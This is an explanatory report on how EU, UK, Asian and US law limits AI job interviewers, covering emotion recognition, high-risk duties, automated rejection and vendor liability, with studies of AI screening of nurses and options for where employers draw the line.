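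The Commission accepts that safety includes protecting life and health, but it allows emotion recognition under the safety exception only if it is strictly necessary and less intrusive methods would not work. A hospital might argue that the exception should apply because choosing calm nurses protects patients, but it could instead watch how applicants handle a simulated emergency. Technology's Legal Edge finds no clear exemption for any system that assesses an interview candidate's emotions.

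### May software still assess emotional skill?

The ban concerns inferring what applicants feel, not assessing how well they deal with feelings. Software can read an applicant's account of calming an angry relative and score how well the applicant understood the relative without inferring the applicant's own emotions. The ban does not prevent this, even if the score is for empathy and the job is nursing.

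The difference is easiest to see by applying the Commission's reading to several things an AI interviewer might do.

| What the software does | Does the emotion ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Marks answers about drug doses | No |
| Marks a multiple-choice test about handling upset patients | No |
| Scores empathy from the words of a transcript | No |
| Notes that the applicant smiled, and infers nothing | No |
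| Infers from the applicant's voice that they are calm | Yes |
| Scores empathy partly by inferring sadness from the applicant's face | Yes |

A role play could therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on how the employer scores it. If software plays the angry relative and judges only what the applicant says, the ban does not apply. If it also uses the applicant's face or voice to judge whether they seem sincerely concerned, the ban probably applies. The same technology would be lawful in training. For example, the European Commission accepts emotion recognition in role plays for trainee teachers, as long as the results cannot affect their evaluation or certification.

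The ban does not cover human interviewers, so a ward manager can still decide from an applicant's face that she is nervous and hold it against her. People are unreliable at this too, and the ban does not rest on any finding that human interviewers are accurate. The Act's recitals give other reasons, including intrusion on privacy and the weak position of workers, and these apply more strongly to software that can examine every second of every applicant's recording.

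People who think AI interviewers should be confined to testing knowledge could cite the ban as partial support. It stops employers from automating one method of assessing emotional skill but does not stop them from automating tests of knowledge. However, it applies equally to programmers and nurses, and it does not prohibit using software to assess the kind of evidence that a structured behavioural interview produces.

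Data-protection law had already restricted some of these methods. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a 2022 case in which Hungary's data-protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recordings of customer calls. The authority said the bank had to consider its employees' interests separately, because their subordinate position made them vulnerable.

### What does high-risk status require?

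An AI interviewer that avoids the emotion ban will usually still be high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists AI for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk, including AI that evaluates candidates. This covers both knowledge tests and empathy scores. Examples in the European Commission's *Employment* include software that scores applicants' written or spoken answers and ranks them to decide who gets an interview, and a ranking tool that considers "cognitive, social and emotional competencies".

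A high-risk system can still be lawful. Mondaq's *The EU's New High-Risk AI Rulebook* lists duties that include risk management, documentation, human oversight and monitoring. The vendor has to check its training data for bias, keep technical records and design the system so a person can understand and override it. The employer has to assign oversight to someone with the training and authority to do it, keep the system's logs and tell applicants that it uses the system. Rejected applicants can ask for an explanation of the software's role.

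The vendor also has to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state that level in its instructions. The Act sets no minimum and does not specify whether accuracy means agreeing with human raters or predicting job performance, so an employer buying an empathy score should ask which of these the vendor's figure measures.

Hospitals and schools may have an extra duty, because public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first using most high-risk systems. A public hospital that wanted to interview nurses with AI would have to consider which applicants the system might harm and what the hospital would do if that happened, but a software company using the same product to hire programmers would not. This is one of the few places where EU law is stricter for many jobs that need emotional skill, although the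 rule depends on the type of employer.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates its publication to 24 July, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it came into force three days later and postponed the duties for AI in employment. The new date is 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

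The postponement did not affect the emotion ban or the duty, in force since August 2026, to tell people when they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. A live AI interviewer with a convincing human voice therefore has to tell candidates that it is an AI.

Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026) explains that the EU AI Act covers companies outside the EU if their AI system's output is used inside it. An American company that uses an AI interviewer to assess candidates in Spain may therefore have to comply.

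### Does it help if a person makes the final decision?

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, state that human involvement has no effect on whether a system's purpose falls within Annex III. Many employers would argue that their AI interviewer only advises a recruiter, but this carries little weight under the draft guidelines. A system evaluates candidates if it appreciably influences the decision, for example by scoring them or putting some ahead of others.

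The Act has exemptions for systems that carry out a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has finished, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. The Commission says the preparation exemption does not apply if the software recommends a result or evaluates the individual case. Software that organises CVs into a searchable database or schedules interviews would qualify, but software that scores a candidate's knowledge of Python would not, even if a recruiter read the score before deciding.

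A system that profiles people can never use these exemptions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, including predicting how they will perform at work. An AI interviewer does this when it scores a candidate, whether the score concerns programming skill or patience.

In one of the Commission's examples, software checks an applicant's professional registration against an official register and reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed". It is exempt from the high-risk category because it only confirms a fact and leaves any problem to a person. The check comes close to a test of knowledge, since bar membership shows that an applicant once passed the necessary exams, but the software doesn't judge any answers. It would be high-risk if it examined the applicant on the law.

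The answer is less clear for software that asks questions but gives no score, as Anna did in the customer-service experiment. None of the examples on the Commission's *Employment* page describes such a system. An employer could argue that the software only does preparatory work, because recruiters listen to the recording and evaluate the applicant themselves. But an interviewer that chooses its own follow-up questions affects what evidence the recruiter hears. If it moves on because an answer is weak, it may already have evaluated the applicant.

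Vendors cannot avoid the rules by splitting a product into parts. If one component asks the questions, another transcribes the interview and a third scores the transcript, the European Commission would assess them as a single system. Transcription alone might be exempt, but not if the transcript is used for scoring.

Under the draft guidelines, an employer may also use AI to look for bias in anonymous records of human interviewers' past hiring decisions without triggering the high-risk duties. This exemption does not apply if the software evaluates the personal characteristics of individual recruiters, because that is profiling.

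These guidelines may still change. The Commission took comments until 23 July 2026 and expected to finalize the guidelines by the end of the year (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*).

### When may software reject an applicant by itself?

The GDPR already limits fully automated rejection. Article 22 gives people a general right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's recitals give online recruitment without human involvement as an example. An employer can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a specific law allows it, or the applicant explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the applicant must be able to give their own view, contest the result and have a person step in.

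This rule causes the most difficulty for the stage version of the claim. If software rejects an applicant in the first round and nobody has looked at the answers, the rejection is solely automated, even though people conduct the next round. An employer with thousands of applicants could argue that it has no other practical way to enter into a contract with anyone, but it would have to explain why a less drastic method would not work.

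A recruiter's signature is also not enough to make a decision human. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. The court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if a bank relied heavily on it when refusing a loan. The same reasoning could apply to an AI interviewer whose score decides who makes the shortlist. On the platform that Aka and colleagues studied, recruiters mostly did not open the link to the interview, so an EU employer with similar habits would struggle to show that a person had made the decision.

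The EU thus has two different tests of human involvement. Under the AI Act, the software remains high-risk even if a recruiter carefully reviews every interview, but that same review can take the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

Several other countries also focus on automated decisions. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 revised the rules on them, according to Faegre Drinker. Since February 2026, employers have had more freedom to make such decisions, but they must tell applicants about them and let applicants challenge the result and have a person intervene. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. The rules are stricter for decisions that use especially sensitive information, such as health data. The Equality Act 2010 separately requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled applicants, whether a person or an AI conducts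 the interview.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, treats AI that makes or influences hiring assessments as "high-impact". Companies that provide it must manage its risks, arrange human oversight and explain its results as far as technically possible. The country's data-protection law also lets people refuse some fully automated decisions that significantly affect their rights, or ask for an explanation.

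China's Personal Information Protection Law gives applicants a similar right to an explanation. It also lets them refuse a decision made by software alone if the decision significantly affects their interests. This gives some legal support to Pang Shi's objection to letting the software veto applicants. The law also treats biometric data as sensitive and generally requires separate consent before a company processes it. Neither rule stops an employer from using software to score communication or personality from an applicant's words.

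### What must a US employer be able to prove?

The United States has no federal law specifically on AI interviews, so the main limits come from discrimination law. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an applicant can challenge a selection method that disproportionately excludes people of one race or sex, even if the employer did not intend this. If the applicant proves the effect, the employer must show that the method is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by identifying an equally useful method that produces a smaller disparity.

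The requirement that tests be job-related is the closest US law comes to addressing which skills an AI interviewer should assess. A hospital could justify testing nurses for empathy more easily than testing data-entry clerks for it. But it would also need evidence that the score measures empathy or predicts job performance, just as the clerks' employer would need such evidence for a typing test. The law therefore prohibits invalid tests of either kind, but only if someone first shows that the test has a discriminatory effect.

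The same legal test applies to human interviewers. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court decided that applicants and workers can bring such claims against subjective judgements as well as standardised tests. An employer that replaced an AI interviewer with a manager's impression of warmth could still face these claims, and would probably have less evidence to defend itself, since a general impression leaves few records.

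The Americans with Disabilities Act more specifically requires employers to give tests in a way that measures the intended skill, not an applicant's difficulty with hearing, speaking or using their hands, unless the test is meant to measure that ability. If speech recognition garbles a deaf applicant's answer, a low score for tax knowledge may reflect her accent. The Act also generally forbids medical examinations before a job offer, which could matter for an emotion test that closely resembles a clinical test for autism.

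The federal government has become less willing to bring cases about unintentional discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department to stop using the theory that unintentional discrimination can be illegal, and that the EEOC deleted its guidance on assessing adverse impact from AI. The EEOC's proposal to withdraw the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule follows the same policy. Applicants can still sue, because only Congress can change the statutes.

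### Which states and cities have rules for AI interviews?

Illinois was the first state to regulate AI video interviews. Since 2020, employers that use AI to analyse recorded video interviews have had to tell applicants beforehand, explain how the AI works and what kinds of characteristics it evaluates, and get their consent. An employer that relies only on the AI to choose who gets an in-person interview must also report the race and ethnicity of those who do and do not get one. This law appears not to cover voice-only interviews, but another Illinois law, in force since January 2026, covers AI in hiring generally. It forbids uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect and requires employers to tell applicants that they use it.

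New York City requires an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses certain automated hiring tools. The audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity, and the employer must publish a summary. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The rules apply only if the software's output counts for more than any other criterion, is used to overrule other conclusions or is the sole basis for the decision. An employer can therefore skip the audit if it uses an AI score as one consideration among several.

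Enforcement in New York has been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's consumer protection department had found one problem in a review of 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The law also relies on employers to judge how heavily they rely on software, which is hard for applicants to check.

California's civil-rights regulations, which took effect in October 2025, mention software that analyses facial expressions, word choice or voice in online interviews. They do not ban it, but they warn that judging someone's tone of voice or expressions may discriminate against people with disabilities and other protected groups, so an employer may have to offer an alternative. A game or puzzle that is likely to reveal a disability may count as an unlawful medical inquiry. These warnings apply more often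 to assessments of emotional skill than to written technical tests, but because they concern the method, they would equally cover a knowledge test that marked applicants on their voices.

Separate California privacy rules apply from January 2027 to technology that replaces, or largely replaces, human hiring decisions. Businesses covered by the rules must notify applicants and, if asked, explain how the technology reached a decision. Applicants can often opt out, but not if the employer uses the technology only to assess ability to do the job and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. This exemption does not distinguish between technical and emotional ability. An employer relying on it for an empathy score would need better evidence of validity than most research so far provides.

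Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 on AI in hiring and other important decisions, then postponed it. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. Employers will have to disclose when automated technology materially influences such a decision, and rejected applicants will be able to correct their data and ask for human review.

A Massachusetts law comes closest to restricting AI interviewers according to which qualities they assess, though it long predates them. It bars employers from using lie detectors on applicants, and its definition includes devices that claim to help judge someone's honesty. In *Baker v. CVS Health*, an applicant argued that a HireVue video interview was a lie detector because the software allegedly used his expressions and voice to assess his integrity. A federal judge allowed the case to continue in 2024, but the parties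 later settled, so no court issued a final ruling on his claim.

The Massachusetts statute covers honesty, not emotional skill, so a hospital there may still use software to judge how well a nurse explains things to patients. But the statute shows that a legislature can forbid employers from using a machine to judge a particular quality while still letting human interviewers judge it. A similar law for empathy would have to define empathy in a way courts could apply and specify whether it covered multiple-choice tests marked by computer.

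In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to propose a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so employers must follow the state rules unless a court blocks or Congress overrides them. Challenges to laws written for AI would have little effect on older statutes, such as the Massachusetts ban on lie detectors.

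### Can the company that makes the software be liable?

Employers often buy AI interviewers from vendors, and a vendor may say that its customers make all the hiring decisions. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, tests that defence. Derek Mobley sued the personnel-software company Workday in February 2023. He said that since 2018 he had applied for 80 to 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). Duane Morris, a law firm, reports that his claims concern race, disability and age.

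Mobley v. Workday is mainly about ranking and rejecting applications, but Mobley's complaint also mentions personality tests he took through Workday's system. He argued that such tests could reveal mental health conditions. An AI interviewer that scores personality or composure could face a similar complaint, and so could one that tests knowledge if it disproportionately rejects older applicants.

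In 2024 the judge allowed Mobley to argue that Workday acted as its customers' agent because they had delegated some of their hiring to it. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed as a preliminary collective action, which other applicants can join. According to Mealey's, she found that the software's rankings could count as a hiring recommendation. The group could be enormous, since Workday said in court filings that its system had rejected about 1.1 billion applications during the period in question, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights.

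Workday has fought the case at every stage. HR Dive reports that in January 2026 the company argued that federal age-discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over unintentional discrimination, a position two appeals courts have taken. The judge let the age claim proceed that March. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Heather Bussing concluded that the order had changed little, despite the attention it received.

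The most recent major ruling came in June 2026. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that the judge let claims against Workday proceed under California's employment law even though many of the applicants lived and sought jobs outside California. The applicants alleged that Workday designed and ran its screening tools from its California headquarters. The judge also rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable only if the employer was. California law can hold an agent directly liable for its own discrimination.

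The same ruling let a claim proceed that software could infer a disability from indirect signs, such as gaps in employment during cancer treatment. The judge dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had raised it too late. She also removed allegations about Workday's own hiring. She has not decided whether any of the tools discriminated.

If the plaintiffs win, vendors will have a strong reason to test AI interviewers before selling them, whatever the interviews measure. A vendor that serves thousands of employers also has enough data to find problems that a single employer would miss.

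## How could the line be drawn, and who should draw it?

The law bans few of the ways software could assess emotional skill, so employers mostly decide for themselves what to leave to human interviewers. Hospitals in South Korea have faced this choice for several years because many use AI to screen newly qualified nurses.

### What happened when hospitals used AI to choose nurses?

Lee, Ryu and Yoo (2026), in *Is the Application of Artificial Intelligence-Based Competency Assessments for Selecting Clinical Nurses*, held focus groups with ten nursing applicants, seven nursing professors and three nurse managers, all of whom had experience with AI competency assessments. These assessments usually combine a self-introduction, a short video interview, a personality test, questions about work situations, and an online game that measures reasoning and multitasking.

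One applicant called it "a contradiction" to use AI to select people who care for patients. A professor thought the assessment made it hard for students to show warmth, and a manager said that many of the questions did not suit nursing. Applicants didn't know the criteria, or even whether a person or a machine had marked them, so they relied on rumours. One had heard that robots reward consistency and practised speaking like a robot. Others worked on their gaze and the shape of their mouths.

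The same groups saw advantages. Students could take the assessment without travelling or missing classes. Managers spent less time on interviews, and one used the results to prepare for meeting applicants in person.

In the study by Lee and colleagues, applicants and educators wanted developers to build a version of the software for nursing that would assess communication and empathy properly. Educators also wanted its results to inform a face-to-face interview, which would give the software less influence over the decision. Lee and colleagues do not report anyone asking hospitals to confine the software to testing knowledge. The participants were 20 volunteers speaking in 2024, so the study shows what some people in nursing think but not how common each view is.

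*Exploring the Association Between AI-Derived Competency Scores and Nurse Retention* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026), a second study, tested whether one of these assessments predicted which nurses would stay in their jobs. It compared 89 nurses who had stayed at a hospital for at least a year with 50 who had left sooner. The assessment, which the company MIDAS IN sells, had given each nurse 59 scores for qualities that included reasoning, empathy and understanding of others.

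Only two of the 59 scores had a statistically significant link with staying. Nurses who scored higher for self-reflection were more likely to stay. Those who scored higher for "behavioural response", which means communicating suitably to achieve goals at work, were more likely to leave. If none of the scores were really connected with staying, about three of the 59 would still be expected to appear significant by chance. The study therefore offers little evidence that the scores predict retention, whether they measure reasoning or empathy. It included only nurses whom the hospital had hired, and it did not measure how they treated patients.

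### Where could a hospital put the line?

A hospital could draw the line by occupation, skill or stage, which are the three versions of the claim. It could also limit the data the software uses or what the software does with a score.

A line based on occupation is the easiest to write into a rule. A hospital could list the jobs, including nursing, whose applicants must have a human interviewer. But people with the same job title do different work. A hospice nurse spends the day with dying patients and their families, while many of a theatre nurse's patients are unconscious. The rule would treat both nurses the same, and it would let software judge how a receptionist treats visitors unless reception was also on the list. An employer could also evade the rule by renaming a job. Jabarian, who ran the customer-service experiment, says in Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job* that the choice between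 AI and a person depends on the role, the skills and the candidates, and that how to make that choice is an open question.

Drawing the line by skill is hard when a question tests both knowledge and compassion, such as how to tell a frightened patient that the doctor has changed a dose. A strict version of the rule would also stop a computer from marking a multiple-choice test about upset patients. The MIDAS IN assessment scores reasoning and empathy together, so the hospital would have to persuade the vendor to remove part of the report. The hospital could also get round the rule by scoring "professional communication" instead of empathy. Even a score meant to measure only knowledge may partly measure how confidently the applicant speaks, as the experiment with hedged answers showed.

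A line by stage is easy to check, because it depends only on whether a person conducted the second round. It doesn't help a good nurse whom the software rejects in the first round. The hospital could also technically comply by adding more rounds of software before the human one, or by reducing the human interview to a five-minute call.

Drawing the line by type of data would let the software use an applicant's words but not their face or voice. EU law already draws this line for software that infers emotions. An auditor can check what data the software receives without defining empathy. However, the rule would allow an inaccurate empathy score as long as it came from a transcript. It would also forbid some reasonable uses of sound, such as checking whether applicants for a telephone advice line speak clearly. A vendor could get around the rule by having the transcript record every pause,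 sigh and laugh.

The last option is to limit what the software may do with its score. It might suggest questions for a human interviewer, recommend who should advance, rank the applicants or reject them. Song and colleagues recommend the mildest of these, in which the interviewer asks the applicant about any concern the score raises and the hospital never rejects anyone on the score alone.

A ban on rejection by software would protect applicants in every job and at every stage, but it would also cover cases where a human check adds nothing, such as an applicant with no nursing licence. Employers could evade it by having a recruiter approve every rejection without reading the answers. Ranking by software can have the same effect as rejection, because a recruiter with time for 100 interviews will start at the top of the list. *Künstliche Intelligenz als Herausforderung für das Arbeitsrecht*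 (Buschmann and Klee, 2025) reports that EU case law may already treat ranking as an automated decision.

A hospital can check whether its reviewers are making the decisions themselves by recording how long they spend on each applicant and how often they disagree with the software. Reading 400 transcripts at five minutes each takes 33 hours, so a recruiter who approves 400 rejections in an afternoon has left the decision to the software. Even careful reviewers will miss some mistakes. Zhao and Wei cite experiments on AI-written CVs in which human checks reduced unsupported claims but did not remove every subtle error.

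Limits on data and on the use of scores are the most promising of the five, because an outsider can check whether the hospital obeys them without deciding what empathy is or which jobs need it. They also work well together, because limiting the data excludes the least reliable evidence and limiting the use of scores reduces the damage when the software scores the rest wrongly.

### Does limiting software to knowledge limit its influence?

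A line drawn by skill has another weakness, even if the hospital follows it honestly. The World Economic Forum's *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane* (2025) recommends a common version, in which conversational AI first finds the candidates with the right skills and recruiters then concentrate on subtler qualities. This means the recruiters can only judge the people the software has passed.

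Suppose 500 nurses apply to a hospital. Software tests their knowledge and passes the top 100, and a person then interviews those 100 to assess emotional skill. If knowledge and emotional skill are unrelated, the most emotionally skilled applicants have the same one-in-five chance of passing as everyone else:

100 most emotionally skilled × (100 ÷ 500) = 20 who reach a human

The software has not assessed anyone's emotional skill, but it has removed 80 of the 100 applicants who have the most of it.

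The loss is smaller if people who know more also tend to have more emotional skill. That is plausible, since both may benefit from general reasoning ability and experience. *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests* (Taylor and Russell, 1939) contains tables that help estimate the effect. The tables were designed to show employers what share of the people a test selects will be satisfactory workers, but they also work here if "satisfactory" means being one of the 100 most emotionally skilled applicants. The estimates depend on knowledge and emotional skill both following a bell curve, and they could be off by one or two people because the tables are rounded.

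The table shows how many of those 100 applicants would reach a human interviewer. The second column gives the total time needed to interview each of them for 20 minutes.

| Applicants who pass the knowledge test | Interview time | No correlation | Correlation of 0.3 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 hours | 20 | 33 | 44 |
| 200 | 67 hours | 40 | 56 | 70 |
| 400 | 133 hours | 80 | 92 | 96 |

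Even with a correlation of 0.5, passing only the top 100 would exclude more than half of the most emotionally skilled applicants. Lowering the pass mark helps much more, but it takes up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

There is a good argument for a low pass mark in nursing. New nurses in South Korea must pass a national licensing exam, so licensed applicants have already shown that they know the essentials. A hospital may still want to catch people who make dangerous dosing mistakes, but it has less reason to prefer someone who came 90th in the knowledge test to someone who came 110th.

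The hospital could instead have a person interview all 500 applicants first and pass the best 100. The result would depend on how well the interviewer judges emotional skill. If the interviewer's ratings correlated with applicants' true emotional skill at 0.3, 33 of the 100 most emotionally skilled would get through, compared with 44 at 0.5 and 56 at 0.7. A knowledge test that correlated with emotional skill at 0.3 would also pass 33 of them. Nobody has a reliable figure for hospital interviewers. The interviews would take 167 hours, and if knowledge and emotional skill were unrelated, only about 20 of the 100 most knowledgeable applicants would be left to take the knowledge test.

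How much this matters depends partly on the number of vacancies. If the hospital needs 20 nurses and there is no correlation, the 20 strong applicants who pass the knowledge test could fill every post. But only a perfect interviewer would pick all 20 from the 100 people who passed, and only about four of the 20 most emotionally skilled applicants would have reached the interview.

A better solution would be to assess both qualities from the start. All 500 applicants could take a short multiple-choice test about handling people alongside the knowledge test, and the hospital could combine the marks. Such a test would measure emotional skill imperfectly, but even a weak measure would give kind applicants some credit before the first cut. A rule that allowed software to test only knowledge would forbid this.

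### What do recruiters want?

Recruiters mostly favour limits that depend on the hiring stage and on how AI is used. Woźniak and Balcerak (2026), in *Recruiters’ Attitudes Toward the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Recruitment Process*, surveyed 120 recruiters in Poland. The recruiters accepted AI more readily early in the hiring process than late, and at every stage they preferred it to advise rather than decide. Those more willing to give up some of their control over decisions were also more willing to accept AI.

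Czernietzki, Westmattelmann and Foege (2026) interviewed 15 recruiters for *AI no matter what?* and found that their trust in AI depended largely on transparency. According to a university summary by Hillbrand, *What shapes recruiters' attitude toward AI systems in personnel selection?*, the recruiters were most positive about AI that handles standardised tasks or supports a human decision, and more critical of using it for complex assessments or to automate selection entirely. In a survey by the job site CV-Library, reported in FMJ's *A Third Recruiters Admit AI Tools Is Filtering Out Top Talent*, 55% of recruiters said that AI assesses soft skills poorly and 72% said that it struggles to identify cultural fit.

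Recruiters know the work well, but they have a stake in the answer because a rule that reserves judgement for people also protects their jobs. Their expectations can also be wrong, as they were in the customer-service experiment.

Recruiters may also have less control than they believe. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 people who used generative AI to recruit in the United States. They generally said that they made the final decision, but AI was helping to define job qualifications, write the criteria for judging interviews and summarise what candidates had said. A recruiter who decides alone but relies on AI-written summaries and criteria is still constrained by what the software produced.

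Many of these recruiters had not chosen to use AI. Some were under pressure from senior managers, and others felt they needed it to keep up with applicants who were using it. They reported only small gains in efficiency. Surati and colleagues worry that recruiters, especially junior ones, are losing the expertise they would need to notice the software's mistakes. The sample is small and included only people who already used AI, but it suggests that in many companies the line moves without anyone deciding where it should be.

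### Who could decide?

Six groups could have a say in where the line goes.

| Who decides | What they know best | What they stand to gain | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | What the job involves | Cheaper and faster hiring | Courts, regulators and sometimes a works council |
| Vendor | How the software works | More sales | Customers, courts and regulators |
| Works council or union | What the job is like for the staff | Good colleagues and protection for existing staff | In Germany, a conciliation committee or labour court |
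| Professional or testing body | Good practice in the profession or in testing | Influence and public trust | Any employer, unless a law or contract makes its standards binding |
| Regulator | Problems that recur across employers | Public confidence | Courts and legislators |
| Applicant | Their own strengths and needs | A better chance of the job | The employer, unless the law protects their choice |

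### Employers and vendors

A careful employer would start with a job analysis, which is a systematic study of what a job requires. For a nursing post, it might go like this:

1. Someone watches nurses at work and asks them and their managers to list the tasks they do.
2. Experienced nurses rate how often each task comes up and how much harm a mistake would cause.
3. The hospital works out which knowledge and skills each task needs, and which of them a new nurse must have on the first day.
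4. It chooses a way to assess each one and decides whether software can do it well enough.

Analysing the tasks in each job gives a more precise line than a list of occupations. The analysis might show that nurses on one ward often have to explain bad news to relatives, in which case the hospital could use a role play with a human assessor. On another ward, careful handovers between shifts might matter more.

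But employers don't always assess what they say they want. Fuller, Sesser and Leeds (2026), in *Job Interviews Aren't Focusing on AI Skills. They Should*, analysed 23,000 interview transcripts and found that interviews often strayed from the skills the employer had listed as priorities. Interviewers kept returning to the same topics and assessed technical ability less rigorously than soft skills. Employers also have a financial reason to conclude that software is good enough. The World Economic Forum article describes a scenario in which conversational AI cut hiring costs by nearly 88%. And if a manager uses a chatbot to write the job analysis, the chatbot's output will help determine the limits on AI interviewing.

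Vendors know things about the software that their customers can't find out. Song and colleagues work at or with the hospital that used the MIDAS IN assessment, but they could not get detailed information about how the vendor trained the system, weighted the evidence or validated the scores. So they could not explain why nurses who scored higher for communication were more likely to leave.

A vendor can also influence hiring through the default settings. If its report opens with a single overall score and marks everyone below 60 in red, many busy recruiters will treat 60 as the pass mark, even if the contract says the hospital makes all the decisions. The vendor could make the product safer by hiding the overall score and showing the evidence for each rating first, but it has little commercial reason to do this unless customers ask. Before signing the contract, a hospital should therefore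 agree on these settings with the vendor and ask for evidence that the product is valid for assessing nurses.

### Works councils and unions

In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them. Under section 95 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's consent to adopt guidelines for selecting new staff. In workplaces with more than 500 employees, the council can also demand such guidelines, which can cover both professional and personal requirements. It could therefore insist on a written rule about which qualities software may assess.

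According to the law firm Freshfields, the Act mentions AI in three places. The council can bring in an outside expert when it has to assess AI, the employer must tell the council in good time about plans to use AI in work processes, and the council's rights over selection guidelines still apply if the employer uses AI to draw them up. The labour court judge Möllenkamp thinks the only practical effect of this last provision is to stop employers from using AI to get around the council's rights over selection criteria.

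According to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), if the employer ignores these rights, the council can ask a labour court for an injunction or take the dispute to a conciliation committee, which may decide whether and how the employer can use the software. The employer also has to pay for the expert, who can ask the vendor for the kind of evidence that the Korean researchers could not get. AlgorithmWatch's *Positionen zum Einsatz von KI im Personalmanagement* (2020) argued that if nobody can explain to the works council how a system works, the employer has not met its legal duty to inform the council.

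These powers have gaps. According to Covington, a general-purpose assistant that only answers questions or summarises text would not usually trigger the rules on selection guidelines. In 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's claim that it should have had a say when a company encouraged staff to use ChatGPT voluntarily through a web browser (Orrick, *AI and German Co-Determination*, 2024). A ward manager who privately asks a chatbot to assess an applicant's answers might therefore escape the council's control. The Act also doesn't cover public or church-run hospitals, which have staff bodies under separate rules. The governing coalition wants to make it easier for employers to introduce AI, so some of these rights may soon change.

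The metalworkers' union IG Metall (2022) says that being rejected for an apprenticeship doesn't mean a young person is stupid, only that they did not fit the employer's selection criteria. It therefore wants works councils and youth representatives to help design those criteria.

*Stakeholder-specific adoption of AI in HRM* (2025) reports on workshops with 12 current and future workers' representatives in Austria, who considered personnel selection the most worrying use of AI in managing staff. They agreed that a person should be able to overrule the software at every step, and some doubted that employers would keep to internal agreements without outside supervision. But one thought a computer would probably be more objective than a person.

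A works council represents current employees, and applicants have no vote. It might defend colleagues who want promotion more strongly than it defends outside applicants. But nurses have to work beside whoever the hospital hires, so they have good reason to care whether the assessment finds people who are competent and kind.

For employers who want a quick agreement, the CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* recommends involving works councils early and writing agreements about categories of AI use, because companies often replace products. A hospital's agreement could let software mark tests that have agreed answers but forbid it to reject anyone whose answers no person has read. These terms would still apply if the hospital changed vendors.

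### Professional bodies and regulators

Testing experts already have a principle that would answer much of the question. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American research and professional associations publish jointly, call for evidence to support each intended use of a score. A hospital following them would ask whether a particular empathy score predicts how its applicants will treat patients on a particular kind of ward, not whether software can assess emotional skill in general. A knowledge score would have to meet the same requirement.

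Nursing bodies could provide a detailed account of good communication with patients, which testing experts lack. The nurses and professors in the Korean study wanted assessments to reflect that kind of communication. A professional body could publish model questions, examples of good and bad answers, and recordings for vendors to test their software on. But it might be too protective of the profession's traditions, and hospitals could ignore its advice.

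A regulator can set binding rules for employers, but it can't study every ward. It is better placed to set general limits that apply to any job, such as restrictions on facial data or a right to human review, than to decide how much empathy a radiographer needs. Existing laws mostly set such general limits.

### Should applicants choose?

Only applicants know, for example, whether a countdown makes them stammer or whether they can find a quiet room for a video call. If they could choose between a human and an AI interviewer, nobody would have to sort jobs by whether they need emotional skill.

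It is hard to predict how many applicants would ask for a person. HRD's *'Not a chatbot': People want people in charge of hiring* reports a staffing company's 2026 survey of more than 3,000 workers, in which 70% wanted people to lead the stage between application and interview. But in the customer-service experiment, most applicants given a choice picked the AI. If nurses behaved the same way, 22% of 500 applicants would ask for a person, and interviewing them for 20 minutes each would take about 37 hours, compared with about 117 hours if 70% asked.

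An applicant's choice of interviewer can also count against weaker applicants, as Jabarian and Reshidi's model showed, so Chicago Booth suggests that policymakers may need to restrict how employers use data on these choices or require them to assign interviewers another way. Employers could treat the choice as a sign of emotional skill too. If hospitals came to believe that warm people prefer human interviewers, applicants would learn to ask for one whether they were warm or not. The choice would soon reveal very little, and the software would save hardly any time.

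A hospital could reduce this risk by hiding an applicant's choice of interviewer from whoever makes the decision. A recording reveals who asked the questions, so the reviewer would have to read transcripts with the interviewer's identity removed and would not hear the applicant's tone of voice. A more modest rule would let any applicant ask for a human interviewer without giving a reason, and forbid the hospital to count the request against them.

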